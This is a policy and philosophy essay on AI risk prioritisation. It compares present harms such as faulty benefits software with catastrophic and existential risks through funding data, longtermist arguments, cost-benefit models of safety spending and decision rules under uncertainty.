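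The survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made 272 experts choose the three areas, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 and disinformation with 22.1. These totals could combine two groups with different priorities, but no single catastrophe had displaced all the experts' other concerns.

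### Money and researchers

Funding for the two kinds of work is very unequal. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025 and is allocating about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* reports that ten foundations, including Ford and Mellon, have committed $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, to work on AI's effects on labour, democracy, education and similar subjects. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes a first round in which $10 million was still waiting for an open call.

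The donors on each side are largely different people, so a gap this wide does not show that one side took money from the other. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If the couple lost interest in AI catastrophe, the money might well go to fighting malaria rather than to audits of benefits software. Competition for money is more likely within a single programme. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on resilience covers biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's impact on young people, so a grant for one could mean less for another. But by 1 November 2026 the foundation had not published the grants it was finalising in June, so outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

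The gap may still matter indirectly. A student who could work on either subject will probably notice which one offers more fellowships, and if too few people train as auditors for a decade, the shortage can't be fixed quickly.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by their keywords and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, but this figure exaggerates the divide between researchers. They classify an author as purely safety only if her papers contain no ethics keywords, and the reverse holds for ethics. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author could therefore never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have moved at least one of them into the "mixed" category. That category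 contains 51 per cent of researchers with two or more papers, although a single stray keyword is enough to put someone there.

Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. Moving from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics researchers can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were random. The divide is therefore modest, as one might expect given Prunkl and Whittlestone's finding that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently. It is also poor evidence of competition, because communities that rarely mix may compete less for the same staff, and the conferences published about as many papers purely on ethics (2,959) as purely on safety (2,874). The more likely problem is that each side lacks the other's tools. For example, Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors looking for bias could use methods that safety researchers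 developed for inspecting how models work internally.

### Legislative time and bargains over rules

The EU is a counterexample to the claim that concern about extinction takes legislative time away from present harms. In 2023, the president of the European Commission mentioned fears of extinction from AI in her annual address, yet negotiators still reached a deal that year on the AI Act, which includes duties covering software used for benefits and hiring. CEPS itself concludes that EU regulators were not swayed. However, the negotiators already had a draft from 2021, and a legislature that started in 2023 might have behaved differently.

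In the United States, recent drafts have combined the two concerns in one bill, and the conflict is over its contents. A draft released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports a backlash from groups including labour unions and consumer advocates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group was also unhappy because it thought the plan did too little about advanced AI.

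Senate negotiators were working on a similar exchange in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. People harmed by today's systems could then lose state protections as part of a deal to prevent future harms. How much protection they would lose depends on the wording, since a freeze on laws about *developing* models might leave a state free to regulate how a benefits agency *uses* them.

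### Measures that serve both

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that concerns about present and later harms mostly strengthen each other. One example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers looking for toxic output can also find out how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Tokson and colleagues expect similar benefits for both concerns from government checks before release and from liability for accidents, which gives companies a reason to test carefully. Laws about present harms would also give legislators something to amend when new dangers appear. Fear of catastrophe could in turn bring in supporters who don't normally care about discrimination or privacy.

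The argument applies better to regulators' powers than to the specific checks they carry out. A regulator that can demand records can use that power to investigate either error rates or hacking ability. But an audit of wrong refusals doesn't show whether a model could break into a power grid, and a disclosure rule limited to catastrophic risks doesn't help a tenant. Legislators have to include both present and later harms in the regulator's remit and pay for experts in each.

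*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a different reason to think that work on present harms complements work on later ones. It argues that present harms can magnify other threats to humanity, much as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, so reducing them also helps guard against those threats. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves their likelihood to later research, so a safety funder can't use it to decide how much to spend on making benefits decisions fair.

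Müller and Spielkamp think work on present and later harms stops being complementary when one side treats extinction as categorically more important. If a small reduction in extinction risk outweighs any present harm, reducing that risk takes priority whenever the two conflict. They are right about such conflicts, but someone who sees extinction this way still has reason to support a measure that reduces both extinction risk and present harm. The objection is therefore strongest where people are dividing a fixed budget.

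### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the camps use an incompletely theorised agreement, a term from constitutional law. People agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, as governments did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Toulmin's commission on medical research reached its agreements similarly. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent.

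They name four promising areas: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. In the last area, the same transparency rule could win support from people worried about surveillance by companies today and from people worried that a future government will use such systems to make its values permanent.

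Stix and Maas also think that open quarrels are damaging, because policymakers start to see experts as rival interest groups. They contrast the nanotechnology community, which split publicly in 2003, with the scientists who agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA in 1975 and those who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Three selected cases can't establish that unity made the difference, but they make the damage from quarrels plausible.

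Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also be so vague that it commits nobody to anything. At the agency, an agreement to "use automation responsibly" would have this problem, while an agreement to "keep a log of every automated decision for two years" would commit staff to something specific. Staff who support the log might still disagree later if it revealed a wave of suspicious claims and someone proposed stricter identity checks that would also turn away genuine claimants.

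### Where the two conflict

Some disagreements are about the policy itself. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that transparency requires no compromise between the camps, but limits on access to powerful models do. If only a few companies have such models, governments can monitor them more easily, which might help to contain a superintelligence. But the limits would also reduce competition, concentrate power, and leave many applications dependent on one model. A single flaw could then expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects.

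The two sides can even disagree about whether the same effect is good or bad. Tokson and colleagues say that some laws on present harms might deter open-source development, which is hard to regulate, and they count this in the laws' favour. Narayanan and Kapoor would count it against them.

Supporters of limits can reply that one mistake is easier to correct than the other. A government can break up a monopoly later, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. This is a serious point, although a company with enough power may be able to prevent its own break-up. How someone weighs these dangers will depend largely on whether she thinks AI could escape human control.

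Preventing misuse can similarly conflict with protecting privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a chatbot that might recognise malicious requests more easily if it had access to users' search histories. Every harmless user would have to give up their search history too.

### A test for any measure

An assessor can ask whether a proposal helps with both present and later harms, helps with one without hindering work on the other, or helps with one while hindering work on the other. She should ask this about each of the four resources, and she needs to know who will bear any losses.

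A duty to report serious AI incidents helps with both present and later harms if the reporting form covers wrongly refused claims as well as agents that break into other systems. If the form covers only incidents that could have killed many people, the duty helps only with later harms. Reporting probably takes little staff time, as long as the agency can export reports from records it already keeps.

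A rule that developers must test new models, at their own expense, for the ability to assist in biological attacks mainly addresses later harms. If the regulator hires extra people to read the results, people with discrimination claims are no worse off. If it instead reassigns the inspectors who investigate discriminatory software, the rule helps with later harms but takes staff away from present ones.

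A ban on openly releasing powerful models would probably hinder work on present harms from the start. The benefits agency could no longer run a new open model on its own computers and let outside auditors examine it, and would depend more on a few vendors. Legislators could reduce this problem by banning only models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, since the agency is unlikely to need such a model to read payslips. If the ban would still hinder work on present harms, they have to decide how much present harm they will accept for a smaller chance of later harm.

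## Weighing present harms against later and larger ones

### A certain 200 deaths against an uncertain 5 million

When no measure reduces both dangers, someone has to compare a harm happening now with a larger one that may never happen. Most analysts start with expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A one in ten chance of saving 50 lives therefore counts as saving five, although the actual number saved will be 50 or none.

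Suppose a government can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same. One would correct faulty AI software in hospitals and would certainly prevent 200 deaths. The other would make it harder to design a virus with AI's help, lowering the chance of a disaster that would kill 5 million people. The programmes would prevent the same expected number of deaths if the second lowered the chance of the disaster by 0.004 percentage points (one in 25,000), because 0.004 per cent of 5 million is 200.

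If the government's analysts estimate that the chance would fall from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent, the virus programme saves 5,000 lives in expectation, far more than the alternative. If their estimate is 100 times too high, the true fall is from 0.010 to 0.009 per cent, and the programme saves only 50. It saves more than the alternative as long as the estimate is less than 25 times too high. Two fairly ordinary fivefold mistakes could together produce an error that large: the true chance of the disaster might be 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the programme might remove a fiftieth of it instead of a tenth.

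In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight. A disagreement of that size would not change the answer here by itself, but it might if the analysts had also overestimated the programme's benefits. The analysts should therefore work at least as hard on whether the programme would do any good as on how likely the disaster is.

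The 5,000 lives are also an average. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the virus programme would make no difference, and in the remaining case it would save 5 million people. Insurers can rely on averages because they cover thousands of similar cars, whose losses even out. A government faces only a handful of possible disasters on this scale, so its results may never even out, and someone can prefer the certain 200 without miscalculating. But a government that always preferred certainty would never prepare for any rare disaster.

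### Discounting, and two reasons for it

Analysts usually discount later costs and benefits, counting them for less with each year of delay. This makes sense for money. If the benefits agency expects to owe a tenant £1,000 in ten years, it can invest £744 now at 3 per cent and pay her in full. Lives can't be invested in this way. Money set aside for saving lives can grow, which is a reason to think about when to spend it, but that doesn't make later deaths any less bad.

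People who discount lives as well as money may do so for either of two reasons, which are easily confused. Pure time preference means caring less about a harm just because it comes later. Doubt about the future means allowing for the chance that the harm never happens or that something else prevents it. Suppose the virus disaster would happen in 30 years. With a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year, its 5 million deaths count as about 2.1 million, and the break-even reduction rises from 0.004 to nearly 0.01 percentage points. If the analysts instead allow a 0.1 per cent chance each year that events make the programme pointless, the deaths count as 4.85 million and the break-even reduction barely changes.

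Pure time preference has strange results over long periods. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh points out that at 5 per cent a year, the life of Christopher Columbus would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people today. People's impatience about their own lives does not entitle them to discount the lives of others, so a government cannot justify such a rate on the grounds that its citizens prefer benefits sooner.

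Doubt about the future is a better reason to discount later deaths, provided the analysts count it only once. If they have already lowered the chance of the disaster because someone may find a vaccine first, they should not also discount the deaths for that possibility.

### The longtermist argument

Longtermists think people should base at least their most important choices mainly on effects in the far future. They reason that future people count as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that people alive today can affect whether they ever live. They therefore give priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

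The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. As Thorstad explains in *High Risk, Low Reward*, survivors of the first war would probably rebuild civilisation. The second war would leave no survivors, so the loss would include every later generation.

Nick Bostrom estimated the size of that loss. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The same reasoning would greatly change the comparison between the government's two programmes. Suppose the virus disaster, if it happened, had a one in a hundred chance of causing extinction. Cutting the disaster's probability by 0.1 percentage points would then save 100 billion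 lives in expectation. Even if the analysts' estimate were nearly 500 million times too high, the virus programme would still save more lives in expectation than the other programme.

Moral theories disagree about whether to count these lives at all. On what Parfit called the total view, creating an additional happy life makes the world better. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing by not existing. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no value, and notes that people talk about being good ancestors. Such talk is weak evidence for the total view, because someone can want to leave her great-grandchildren a decent world without thinking that she would wrong them by having no children.

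### How long a difference would last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney accepts the total view for the sake of argument and asks how long the effects of a present choice would last. Preventing extinction this century may eventually stop making a difference, either because a later catastrophe ends humanity anyway or because, had humanity died out, another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere.

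If the chance of such an event is *r* each year, the difference lasts about 1/*r* years on average. At 0.1 per cent a year, that is 1,000 years, even if the Earth stays habitable for 500 million years. The risk works like a discount rate, because a benefit *t* years away counts for e^(−*rt*) of its full value. This discount reflects doubt about the future rather than a preference for earlier benefits.

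The formula applies to smaller projects too. Suppose campaigners win a law requiring a caseworker to check every refusal of benefits. Each year there is a 3 per cent chance that a government repeals the law and a 2 per cent chance that a government would have passed it without the campaign. The campaign then makes a difference for about 20 years on average. Tarsney suspects that reforms of institutions and values are generally easier to undo, or to achieve later, than humanity's survival.

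He then compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. He calculated this deliberately low figure by assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance by one percentage point, and then giving the $1 million its share of that increase. The table shows the value of the work on existential risk as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

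| Yearly chance of cancellation | Average duration | If humanity stays on Earth | If it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

On Earth, the work on existential risk is the better choice only if the yearly chance of cancellation is below about one in 80 million, which seems very demanding. But if $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and well-being on Earth rose to a hundred times its present level, a yearly chance of up to 0.6 per cent would be low enough. The result therefore depends on quantities that nobody can measure.

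Uncertainty about *r* strengthens the case for longtermism. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to longtermism's critics, cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought this at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate, humanity has about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, compared with 37 per cent at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average these chances, which gives 18 per cent, about the same as a constant risk of 0.017 per cent a year. The average comes almost entirely from the lower rate, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long at Stern's.

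### Whether a higher risk strengthens the case

Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* argues that reducing the risk of extinction is often less valuable when the risk is greater, though the reverse seems natural. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect about five more centuries, so removing all of this century's risk saves 20 per cent of five centuries, or one century. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, removing this century's risk saves 1 per cent of a hundred centuries, which is also one century. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth only a twentieth as much in the more dangerous world, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway.

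Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by supposing that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in each later one, removing this century's risk adds about 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Tarsney considers the idea plausible but speculative, and notes that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry experts now.

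In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also questions Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point. For humanity to have that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, while many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. This seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require an enormous improvement, most of it in centuries that people today can barely influence. Thorstad adds that such estimates neglect population change, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below a billion.

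He recalculates a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to show how much these corrections matter. They considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the existential risk from biotechnology by 1 per cent. On one of their three models, it would save a year of life for between $18 and $50. Allowing for a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000, and counting only the reduction in this century's risk raises it to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, but governments often pay tens of thousands. The programme might therefore still be a reasonable purchase for a health ministry, even though it no longer outweighs everything else.

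### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Tarsney shows how little confidence the longtermist needs. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle other stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. The work on existential risk is then 47 times as valuable as the health programmes, and nearly all of that value comes from the one in a million chance that both are true. Tarsney also offers cautious minimum probabilities for more exotic possibilities, such as filling the galaxy with simulated minds. An anonymous reviewer replied that some of these might deserve a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement.

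*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) describes where this could lead a regulator. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a particle that would collapse the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone could justify a ban. By the same reasoning, a vendor could tell the benefits agency that its fraud filter has a one in a billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ future lives, and no number of tenants left unpaid would outweigh the claim.

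Ignoring small probabilities also causes a problem. In a hypothetical sequence of gambles, each would save ten times as many lives as the one before, at 99 per cent of the probability. Each seems better than the last, but if the first is certain to succeed, the chance of saving anyone after 2,000 steps is about two in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to accept that at least one step is not an improvement, and it is hard to say which.

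Phillips-Robins's partial answer is that an analyst should believe a claim less as its promised payoff grows. A claim to save ten lives is plausible, but a claim to save billions suggests that someone has made a mistake. He would start with the numbers but require a convincing argument in words whenever they rely on a very small chance of an enormous result. The vendor would have to explain how a fraud filter could prevent extinction. The programme against the virus could pass this test, and its one in a thousand chance of making a difference is not tiny by everyday standards. Leigh puts the yearly chance of a house fire at about one in 300, and many people insure against that.

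### Shulman and Thornley's case without future generations

Governments can make a case for preventing catastrophes by counting only the benefits to people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, advise even longtermists to rely on this case in politics. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the longtermist argument taken literally would require a government to cut pensions and medical care to pay for projects such as underground colonies, and that government would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

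They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. They propose that the United States spend $400 billion over a decade on reducing all three risks, and assume that this would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

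To put a dollar figure on the reduction, they use the value of a statistical life. If people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them would pay $7 million in total to prevent one death on average. The proposal would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About 80 per cent of the discounted benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is more than the cost.

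These choices are cautious, and with less cautious ones Shulman and Thornley get benefits over twenty times the cost. The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a great many worlds like this one and judging that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, the proposal breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were half what they assume.

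The case is also stronger for pandemics than for AI. Shulman and Thornley can justify the spending on pandemics, which is most of the money, from the historical record alone, since a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has happened about once a century. Work on AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion and has no such record to support it. On the same cautious figures, though, $10 billion would break even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI has even a 1 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe this decade would need to believe only that the money could remove about a 650th of that risk.

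Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to achieve most of what longtermists want, because the most promising measures come first and later ones overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and an early-warning system might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

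### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone and reaches much larger sums. He starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

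In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a set period. His baseline is a 1 per cent risk over ten years, of which spending could remove up to half. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. He gives future generations no weight. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

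| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP gets rid of a fifth of the removable part, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

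The result is less robust than it looks in the table, because larger changes to the assumptions reduce the best amount to spend to zero. This happens if the risk is 0.1 per cent, or if money is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

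The forecasts from the 2022 tournament fall on either side of the threshold for spending. If the risk of extinction by 2100 is spread evenly over the decades, the AI experts' estimate of 3 per cent is about 0.4 per cent a decade, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is about 0.05 per cent a decade. With Jones's other baseline figures, the experts' estimate would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, and the superforecasters' estimate would justify no spending.

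Jones's baseline would cost the United States over $4 trillion a year, about a hundred times as much as Shulman and Thornley's whole proposal. Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of particular measures, while Jones assumes that society can always buy more safety, at a declining rate that he chose because it seemed plausible. Nobody has listed $4 trillion worth of useful safety projects. His model is good evidence that a 1 per cent risk would justify spending far more than governments do now, but it gives little guidance on how much more.

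### AlgorithmWatch's objections

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, in their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, object that this reasoning is falsely precise because it treats experts' personal judgements about AI as if they were frequencies. They add that multiplying even a 1 per cent chance by an almost unlimited number of future people makes any present concern look trivial. They also suspect that analysts favour dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model, though they accept that this suspicion needs empirical research. In a longer chain, human rights violations might weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, which they consider about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI.

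The complaint about future generations does not apply to Jones's baseline or to Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, since neither counts them. Shulman and Thornley also worry that longtermist sums would override everything else, so they keep them out of government. The complaint about precision applies to both. Shulman and Thornley turn a judgement about imaginary worlds into 0.1 percentage points and then, after several multiplications, into $646 billion, which looks like a measurement. Jones tests a wide range of assumptions, which is the right response, but he also chose the range, so the fact that 65 per cent of his simulations favour spending at least 1 per cent of GDP doesn't mean there is a 65 per cent chance that such spending is wise.

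An analyst can deal with much of this by publishing the break-even figure, a reduction of about 0.06 points, instead of the $646 billion. The possible bias towards short causal chains is harder to correct. Shulman and Thornley count only deaths in a sudden catastrophe, so a gradual loss of democratic control would not appear in their total.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp's other main objection is that these calculations only seem neutral. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so a calculation about it appears impartial. But dignity and justice are hard to quantify, and analysts give them less weight for that reason alone. This is also true of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jones calculates how much a representative person should spend, which leaves open whether the money should come from AI companies or from disability benefits. Leaving out future people isn't neutral either,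 since it favors the person-affecting view.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp's alternative puts rights first, involves the people affected, and relies on evidence about particular systems. It would work well for the benefits agency examining its own software. It is less useful to a finance minister with $10 billion to allocate, who still has to decide how much reducing the chance of catastrophe is worth. They are open to quantitative methods that don't obscure principles of justice and autonomy, so a minister could use a break-even figure that meets that condition.

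### What the sums leave out

**Fairness to people harmed now.** Expected value doesn't account for who bears a harm. If the government chooses the virus programme, 200 patients will die from faults that it knew about and could have corrected. They get the same protection from the virus as everyone else, but they die because the government chose to provide it. Hansson would ask what reason the government could give each of them. The future victims of the virus deserve a reason too, although nobody can name them yet, so his question doesn't settle the choice. It does count against a policy of always making the same patients wait in order to protect a larger number of people.

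The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk, not on whether they agreed to let an AI company expose them to one. People alive today can at least vote and complain, but those not yet born, as Leigh points out, cannot vote, bargain or sue, so someone has to speak for them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI, combined with longtermism, displace democratic oversight and present private companies as the proper guardians of humanity's future. Even someone who accepts the longtermists' calculations can object when the companies creating the risk also decide how much of it the public should bear.

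**Irreversibility.** Most bad policies leave people who can correct them, but extinction would leave nobody, so Leigh treats it as different in kind from even the worst war or depression. A sum of the lives lost captures part of this difference but omits the loss of any chance to discover that the sum, including its moral assumptions, was wrong. Irreversibility also matters on a smaller scale today. The agency can repay a month's benefit with interest, but it can't easily give a family back the home they lost in the meantime, so it should deal first with the errors that lead to evictions.

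**Responsibility.** A philanthropist choosing between the two programmes caused neither problem and may reasonably fund whichever does more good. The benefits agency, however, owes claimants their money because its own software refuses their valid claims, much as a driver who has hit a cyclist owes her help even if a donation to charity would save more lives. An AI developer also has a responsibility to address later harms, because it is building the systems that may cause them. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would place the cost on the industry that creates the danger, without taking money from claimants.

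### What survives disagreement about moral theory

Some of these considerations matter on almost any moral theory. A utilitarian counts the 5 million possible victims because of their well-being. A rights theorist objects to exposing them to a risk without their consent. A person who gives no weight to creating future lives still cares about the victims, because most of them are already alive. All three therefore have reason to pay to substantially reduce the chance of a disaster within the next few decades. They can also agree that an organisation should stop the harm it is causing, though the utilitarian might say so mainly because people need to trust public bodies. Each also has a reason to avoid irreversible losses, since each might be mistaken.

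Reasonable people reject appeals to the value of creating future lives, to pure time preference, and to tiny chances of vast benefits. An assessor can check whether her conclusion depends on one of these by repeating the calculation without it. The virus programme beats the hospital programme by 25 to 1 when she counts only the 5 million, so a person-affecting critic has no reason to dispute the total. If it had won only because of 10¹⁶ future lives, she would have to say so, and decision-makers could then debate the total view openly. A rights theorist might still choose the hospital patients, and no version of the calculation would show that he was wrong.

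At the agency, this reasoning favours dealing first with mistaken refusals. The agency caused them, it can measure them, and some lead to losses it cannot repair. It should then assign staff to prepare for forged claims if the chance of a wave of forgeries is above 5 per cent, the break-even figure on the costs assumed earlier. If the director's staff disagree about whether the chance is that high, moral theory won't help them, because they disagree about the facts.

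## Choosing a policy when probabilities cannot be agreed

A break-even probability doesn't help the director if her staff cannot agree whether the chance of a wave of forgeries is above it. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, because some forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years and others don't expect it for decades. Several decision rules need no probabilities, but each relies on some other assumption, and they can lead to different policies from the same facts.

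### Three policies and three futures

Suppose a government must choose among three policies. It could restrict now, by licensing developers and limiting access to the most capable models. It could prepare and review, by paying for tests, early warning and stronger hospitals and power grids, and reconsidering limits every year. Or it could work only on present harms, such as faulty benefits software. Its analysts estimate the total loss from each policy in three possible futures. The figures are invented.

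| Policy | Transformative AI within 3 years | In 10 to 15 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Prepare and review | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| Present harms only | 100 | 45 | 5 |

Restrictions do more harm the later transformative AI arrives, because the country goes without useful technology for longer. Working only on present harms does little harm if transformative AI never comes, but is disastrous if it comes soon.

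Under maximin, the government looks only at the worst figure in each row. These are 30, 40 and 100, so it restricts now.

Minimax regret compares each policy's loss with the loss under the best policy for the same future. If AI arrives within three years, the smallest available loss is 20. A government that had prepared would lose 40, so its regret would be 20. Under this rule, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is to prepare and review.

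| Policy | Regret: within 3 years | Regret: 10 to 15 years | Regret: never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 0 | 6 | 25 | 25 |
| Prepare and review | 20 | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| Present harms only | 80 | 23 | 0 | 80 |

Advisers willing to state probabilities can calculate expected losses instead. One adviser might give the three futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another might give them 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90.

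| Policy | Adviser who expects AI soon | Adviser who doubts it will come |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 12 + 8.4 + 3 = 23.4 | 0.4 + 2.24 + 27 = 29.64 |
| Prepare and review | 24 + 6.6 + 1.2 = 31.8 | 0.8 + 1.76 + 10.8 = 13.36 |
| Present harms only | 60 + 13.5 + 0.5 = 74 | 2 + 3.6 + 4.5 = 10.1 |

The first adviser would restrict now and the second would work only on present harms, although they agree on every figure in the original table.

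If all three futures get the same weight, the result depends on how the analysts divided up the future, so the method is not neutral. With the current three columns, the average losses are 26, 24.7 and 50, and preparing has the lowest by a small margin. If the analysts split the first column into "within 18 months" and "18 months to 3 years", with the same losses in both, the averages become 24.5, 28.5 and 62.5. Restricting then has the lowest average loss, although nothing about AI has changed.

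Each of the three policies comes out best under some rule or set of weights. An official who already prefers one could therefore pick the rule that favors it, so the government should choose its rule before anyone fills in the table.

### When maximin is reasonable

John Rawls, whose contract theory relies on maximin, thought it suited situations with three features rather than everyday choices. The chooser can't estimate the probabilities, she cares very little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees her, and the other options could end in ways she could hardly accept. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take B, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

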